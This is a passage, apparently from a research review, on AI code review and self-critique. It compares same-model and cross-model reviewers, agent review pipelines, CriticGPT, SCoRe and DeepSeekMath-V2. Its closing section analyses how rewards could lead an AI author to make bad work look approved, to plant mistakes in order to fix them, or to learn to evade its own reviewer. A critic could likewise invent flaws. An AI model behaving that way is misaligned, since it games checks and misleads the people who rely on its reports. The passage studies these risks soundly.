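Song's experiment is a poor test of shared blind spots because, according to the run logs, Claude planted the errors itself. A model has to know the true fact to plant a false one. A copy would be expected to miss mistakes that come from something the author doesn't know, so the test contains few of them. A different model's advantage could be larger on natural errors. Xiang and colleagues did use natural errors, but their reviewers differed too much in ability for the results to settle the question.

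The GPT-5.4 reviews are also in some doubt because the model could have seen the list of planted errors. It ran inside a coding program that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of the reports mentions the list.

Song looked for the same effect in ReaLMistake, a public collection of model answers with known errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the detection rate for faulty answers by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The models dated from early 2024 and judged whether an answer contained an error, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit in code review.

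A developer with access to only one model may get some variety by changing the instructions. In a small security audit of two C libraries, Song had three models each review the code as an attacker, a defender and an architect. On average, two reviews by the same model from different perspectives shared 23% of their findings, while reviews by two different models from the same perspective shared 15%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so some of the variety may have come from false alarms.

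### How coding agents use reviewers

Anthropic's Claude Code team relies mainly on copies. About 90% of the team's code is written and reviewed by Claude, according to Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. The steps are set out by Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*:

1. Claude runs the tests on its change, and a second agent reviews the changed lines in a fresh context.
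2. The author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Several agents then search it for bugs in parallel.
3. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the surviving reports by severity. A separate review looks for security problems.
4. A classifier estimates the risk of the change and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person.
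5. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly undo a bad change.

An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change. The votes are meant to filter out false objections before anyone spends time on them, but they can also discard real bugs. Kwon (2026) points out in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that a filter like this can raise precision, but the final report doesn't show how many of the discarded findings were true. In Song's earlier pilot, by contrast, the copies checking the reports accepted all of them.

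Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The process as a whole seems to have coped with the growth. But the rest of the process changed along with the review, so we can't tell from these figures how much the fresh reviewers or the votes contributed.

In notes on a recorded discussion of Claude Code in July, Willison wrote that the team still reviews critical changes manually but increasingly relies on automated review for the outer layers of the product. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a service for customers that sends a team of agents to every pull request.

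Google's coding agent Jules has a single critic that reviews each change before the user sees it. The critic flags problems but doesn't fix them (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). Jules revises the code, and the critic can review each new version until it finds no more problems. Jules can ignore a bad objection, so this design avoids the arrangement in which GPT-5.5 overwrote working programs. Korevec and colleagues don't report how often Jules ignores bad objections, or whether the critic and Jules use the same model.

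Repeating a review until the reviewer has no objections can take a long time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a blog post by the software developer paddo, reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

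### One developer's log

The same post criticises Anthropic's process for using only Claude as a reviewer, because copies of the same model can share a blind spot. In this developer's process, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews a change after Claude has reviewed it, and Claude then checks each finding against the code. The log for September 20 to October 27, 2026 contains 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read someone else's files. About a quarter of the findings were wrong.

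The log is good evidence that a change can still contain serious faults after Claude has reviewed it, but it can't show that the second reviewer found them because it was a different model. Every change in the comparison had a further review, but never from a fresh copy of Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. In Song's experiment, two Claude sessions together found 64 planted errors, though no single session found more than 56.

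The reviews may also have differed in effort and coverage. Claude reviewed at medium effort, so it may have missed bugs that it would have found with more time. The developer's agents sometimes changed the code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs did not exist when Claude looked. Claude also decided which findings were real, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports, with only spot checks by the developer.

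The 51 reviews are also not independent, because the 44 serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Kwon's results show how much this can matter. Kwon ran each review method three times on each of eight pieces of code with planted defects. Two passes, with the second model unable to see the first one's findings, caught the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while a single pass caught it in 14. The difference is significant if all 24 runs count as independent (p = 0.017), but not if the eight pieces of code are the units (p = 0.0625).

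Reviews also vary from run to run. Two of Kwon's methods began with identical prompts, but after the first round one had caught the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. Kwon did not check whether the model version and settings were also identical. Still, if repeating a prompt can produce a difference of five, the first model might have reported a bug that only the second model found if it had been run again.

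In a fair comparison, every change Claude had reviewed would go both to another model and to a fresh Claude session, with the same prompt and effort. Someone who didn't know which reviewer wrote each report would then check the reports. If the other model found more real bugs, the developer would have a reason to use it, although it might have found more because it is more capable.

In another test, which controlled for repetition, the developer had several models make the same real changes to a program a number of times and graded the results with tests from the original fix. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed. Claude's failures are evidence of a repeated mistake that running it again did not correct. However, the models were writing code in this test, so it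 does not show whether Gemini would have noticed the mistake while reviewing Claude's version.

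## Training, tools and other outside evidence

A separate attacker may outperform the authoring model for reasons other than being separate. Developers may have trained it to criticise, or it may run code, search the web or read files that the author never used. If these advantages explain its success, a developer could give the author the same training and tools instead of running a second agent.

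### Rereading a draft and testing it

A reviewer that only rereads the working-days function may make the author's mistake about how Python numbers the days. Running the function on a real week will expose the wrong count even if the reviewer misunderstands `weekday()`.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had models review their own answers with and without tools. For factual questions, the model first answered from memory. It then wrote a search query, read an extract of up to 400 characters from the top page, and could search again. It used what it found to write a critique and a new answer, for up to three rounds. In a version without search, the model received the same prompt but supplied the evidence from memory. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each of three sets.

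| Draft | Review | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | None | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| From memory | Without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| From memory | With search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| With search | None | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |
| With search | With search | 60.4% | 75.5% | 37.9% |

When the authoring model drafted from memory, reviewing the draft with search raised scores by an average of 6.7 points, and reviewing it without search raised them by 1.5. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, this comparison alone would be unfair, because the author could have searched while drafting. When it did, the results varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, searching while drafting brought nearly all of the gain, and the review added nothing. On AmbigNQ, it made almost no difference to the draft's score, but the review still added 8.4 points. On TriviaQA, it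 lowered the draft's score by 9.2 points, and the review mainly made up that loss. An author can therefore benefit from search without a second agent, but on some questions it also needs to check its answer in a separate step.

Tools added less when ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a review raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.0% when the program was not run and to 78.2% when it was. Running a program shows whether it crashes and what number it produces, but not whether that number answers the question.

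Tests have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a test suite inherits the author's assumptions if the process that wrote the code also wrote the tests. The working-days function's author might test it only on a Monday-to-Friday week, get the expected 5, and miss the Saturday bug. *VeriHarness* therefore gives its reviewers both tools and written instructions on what to check. For example, a reviewer can use a tool to read a financial table and follow an instruction to confirm that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

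A more recent paper, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), tested how tools affect OpenAI's GPT-5 when it reviews changes to open-source programs. When the model saw only the proposed change, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it had access to the whole program and could run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

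### When the author has the same tools

Kamoi and colleagues considered it fair to add code execution at the review stage, because a model could not easily use it to improve a first draft. That reason applies less to current coding agents, which write and run code in the same session. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that models working on command-line tasks almost always ran their programs, ran tests or inspected files before finishing, although their prompt didn't tell them to. A separate reviewer with the same tools can still run different tests, but the author could have obtained the same evidence.

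*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares tests by the model that built a program with tests by a verifier working in a fresh context. The verifier's tests did better on 11 planted faults, the builder's did better on 1, and the two were equal on 34. The difference was significant, but the faults that separated them were in places where the builder had written correct code without testing it. The verifier's tests would protect the program against later mistakes in those places, but the builder's code had no bugs there for them to find.

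Independent verification also used 67,000 to 126,000 extra tokens per unit of work, so the additional computation could explain part of its advantage. A verifier from another provider did worse than the copy. The copy did better on 13 faults, the two tied on 33, and the other provider's verifier did better on none. In this experiment, a fresh context and more testing helped, but a different model did not.

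*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of research on automated testing, recommends a control that would help separate these explanations. One agent would do all the jobs in a single context, with the same total budget as the separate agents.

Other comparisons with tools give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues' separate reviewer, which could run tests, helped more than having the author recheck its work, but the reviewer was usually a different model from the author. *Vestrum* (2026), a system that searches for better ways to run an agent, tried several checks on finished work. A reviewer that hadn't written the work produced no gains on the hidden tests and caused a new loss. When the agent checked each requirement itself, it gained on two tasks but lost on others. Neither arrangement clearly won, and these trials covered so few tasks that they are weak evidence.

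A separate reviewer without enough evidence can also do badly. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the ten reviewers distinguished the correct implementation from the wrong one in only 4–19% of the matched pairs. They limit this conclusion to reviewers given the information used in the experiment.

### When the author knows the right answer

The correct answer is about the strongest evidence an author could receive. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested whether small models could use it to find the flaws in their own reasoning. They gave eight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, questions on mathematics, logic and sports. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they showed it its original reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences that would have led it to the correct answer without revealing it. The model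 then tried the question again with the hint.

Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. In a control without hints, the experimenters told the models that their answers were wrong and asked again, which raised accuracy by 2.45 points. That message can give the answer away, as in the sports questions, where the model had to decide whether a statement was plausible and so had only one other answer to choose. The control didn't cover every combination of model and question set, so the difference of about 2 points is only a rough measure of what the hints added.

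Many of the hints were too general or contained contradictions, and longer hints tended to come with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its mistake when given the right answer is unlikely to find it without that answer. For models of this size, the result suggests that evidence can show that an answer is wrong without helping the model identify why.

But the test requires more than finding a flaw. A model might identify its mistake and still write a poor hint, especially since it can't mention the answer, or it might write a good hint and then fail to follow it. The average gain also depends on how many answers were wrong at the start. A gain of 4.4 points would be a repair rate of 44% for a model that began with 90% accuracy, but only 9% for one that began with 50%.

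Larger models seem to make better use of known answers. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5, critiqued their answers after seeing the correct ones. Some kept defending their original mistake, though this happened much less when they had to restate the correct answer and judge their original response before explaining anything. Using the stored critiques to answer new questions raised the models' accuracy by an average of 8.1 points. Stored examples with correct answers but no critiques raised it by about 3.5 points, so the explanations themselves helped. However, the critiques could state the correct answer, and the models applied them to new questions rather than retrying the ones they had got wrong.

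### Training an author to correct itself

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach Google's Gemini models to revise their answers. They first tried training on examples in which a right answer followed a wrong one, but the model learned little. The wrong answers came from the original model, and training changed the mistakes it made, so the examples no longer matched them. The model also tended to give its best answer immediately and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same behavior, because a model can earn a high reward on its training problems without correcting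 itself.

Their method, called SCoRe, has two stages:

1. The model answers each problem twice and earns a reward for a correct second answer. A penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so the model has to learn to improve them on the second attempt.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them. A smaller penalty limits how far it drifts from the original model.

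Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the penalty, the total reward in the second stage is:

reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

α sets the size of the bonus. If it is 2, a model earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. This could teach the model to make a mistake so that it can correct it. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, a set of competition problems, where first answers became more accurate.

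The table compares the models before and after SCoRe, with the results converted into the repair rate f and the damage rate b. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Model | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers repaired (f) | Right answers broken (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| MATH | After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |
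| HumanEval | Original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval | After SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

On MATH, the effect of self-critique went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

SCoRe also did better than voting alone with an equal budget. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points when half of the solutions were first answers and half were corrections, followed by a vote. Like Tsui's fine-tuning on examples with corrections, SCoRe shows that training can reduce a model's weakness at reviewing its own work.

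#### Learning which objections to accept

In a review, the author also has to decide whether an objection is right. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to make this decision. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer without knowing whether that answer was correct. It then returns to the answering role, decides whether the objection is right, and gives a final answer. It earns rewards for correct answers and for judging the objection correctly, and loses points for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a valid correction.

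Across nine benchmarks, the training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy after an objection from 50.0% to 55.9%. Training with objections from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, instead of the model's own gave no measurable further benefit, with a gain of 5.1 points rather than 5.9. SCoRe raised accuracy by 3.2 points in the same comparison, but the model still abandoned correct answers about as often as before.

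The training made the author more accurate but also less likely to change its answer when challenged. In a separate test with 17 sources of opposing answers, when Qwen3-8B was right and the objector wrong, training raised the share of cases in which the model ended on the right answer from 53.3% to 88.9%. When the objector was right and the model wrong, that share fell from 84.1% to 53.3%. At those rates, the trained model does better overall only if it is right at the start of more than about 46% of such disagreements. A team that trains its author this way and pairs it with a very reliable attacker could lose some of the attacker's valid corrections.

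### Training a separate critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. The paper compares it with a version of ChatGPT that started from the same weights, so the differences between the two models came from later training.

For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also tried to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became the reward for training CriticGPT.

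CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT or experienced contractors did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that training a model to criticize can help much more than a modest advantage in general ability.

CriticGPT's advantage was less clear on code with natural errors. Without an additional search for the best critique, it could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had received more training. When McAleese and colleagues compared it with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the errors and made fewer false reports.

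CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones, so a critic can seem more skilled partly because it reports more. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reports caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor agreed that there was a serious problem in 24% of the examples the critic flagged. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" examples. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged examples.

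### Training the author and checker together

Newer systems train one model to both write and critique. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

They first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's. But a verifier could get the right score for a bad proof while describing flaws that didn't exist, so they trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Adding the meta-verifier's judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making its scores less accurate.

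When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to write and grade a proof in a single response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof after receiving the verifier's criticism, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly. They therefore changed its reward to:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

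The self-assessment counts only to the extent that the model's score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the model's analysis. With a perfect analysis, a fully correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as fatally flawed and nothing if the model rates it as correct.

The proof-writing model and the verifier then improved in turn. The proof-writing model started from the verifier's weights, and the next verifier started from a model trained to both write and verify proofs. As the proofs got better, their mistakes became harder to find. To create new training data for the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected many reviews of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported flaws. This process replaced human grading in the last two rounds.

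After training, the model could grade its own proofs well enough to improve them. The proofs it scored highest out of 32 attempts were significantly better than the average attempt. The final verifier measured this improvement, so errors shared by the model and the verifier may have inflated it. Human experts graded the competition results, however. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90.

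For these competition results, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. It generated 64 separate reviews of each candidate proof and used the criticisms to write new versions. The experiment shows that a model that writes proofs can also learn to check them, but it does not show that one review written in the same response as the proof is as good as many separate reviews.

### What the rewards encourage

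An author that is rewarded whenever a reviewer accepts its work can earn the reward by improving the work or by making bad work look good. If the author's own rating decides whether the work is accepted, it only has to rate the work highly. A separate critic can instead be rewarded for finding flaws that a test or a person confirms, so it has no reason to approve bad work.

This argument supports using a separately trained attacker, but not a fresh copy of the author, because the same rewards shaped the copy and telling it to attack doesn't undo their effect. The argument doesn't require separate weights, since DeepSeekMath-V2 learned both to write proofs and to critique them under different rewards. The model originally tended to overrate its own proofs, which fits the argument, but Shao and colleagues did not show that earlier rewards had caused this.

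Rewarding a critic for finding flaws creates its own problem if nobody confirms them, since the critic can earn more by inventing some. The right level of caution depends on what happens to its reports. Trębacz and colleagues calculate the value of reporting a possible bug as:

value = p × saving − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a report takes 5, and a false alarm wastes a further 60. A report is then worth making if the probability that it is right is above 54%. If a false alarm wastes only the 5 minutes of checking, the threshold falls to 8%. This is why Trębacz and colleagues use different checkers for training and for deployed code review. A checker that scores an author during training can be oversensitive, but developers may stop using a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms.

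If the author and critic are trained together and share a reward, the critic may also learn to raise objections that are easy to dismiss. Abbasloo and Cheng avoid this by giving the model no reward when it acts as the opponent. An author can also learn which mistakes its checker misses. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its code reviewer are the same underlying model trained for different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to avoid its own checks.

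So far they have found no clear sign of this. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. But when the reviewer had less time to think, it missed more of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code. Codex's mistakes may be subtler, or the reviewer may share some of the misunderstandings that caused them. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and it includes only problems that people had already confirmed.
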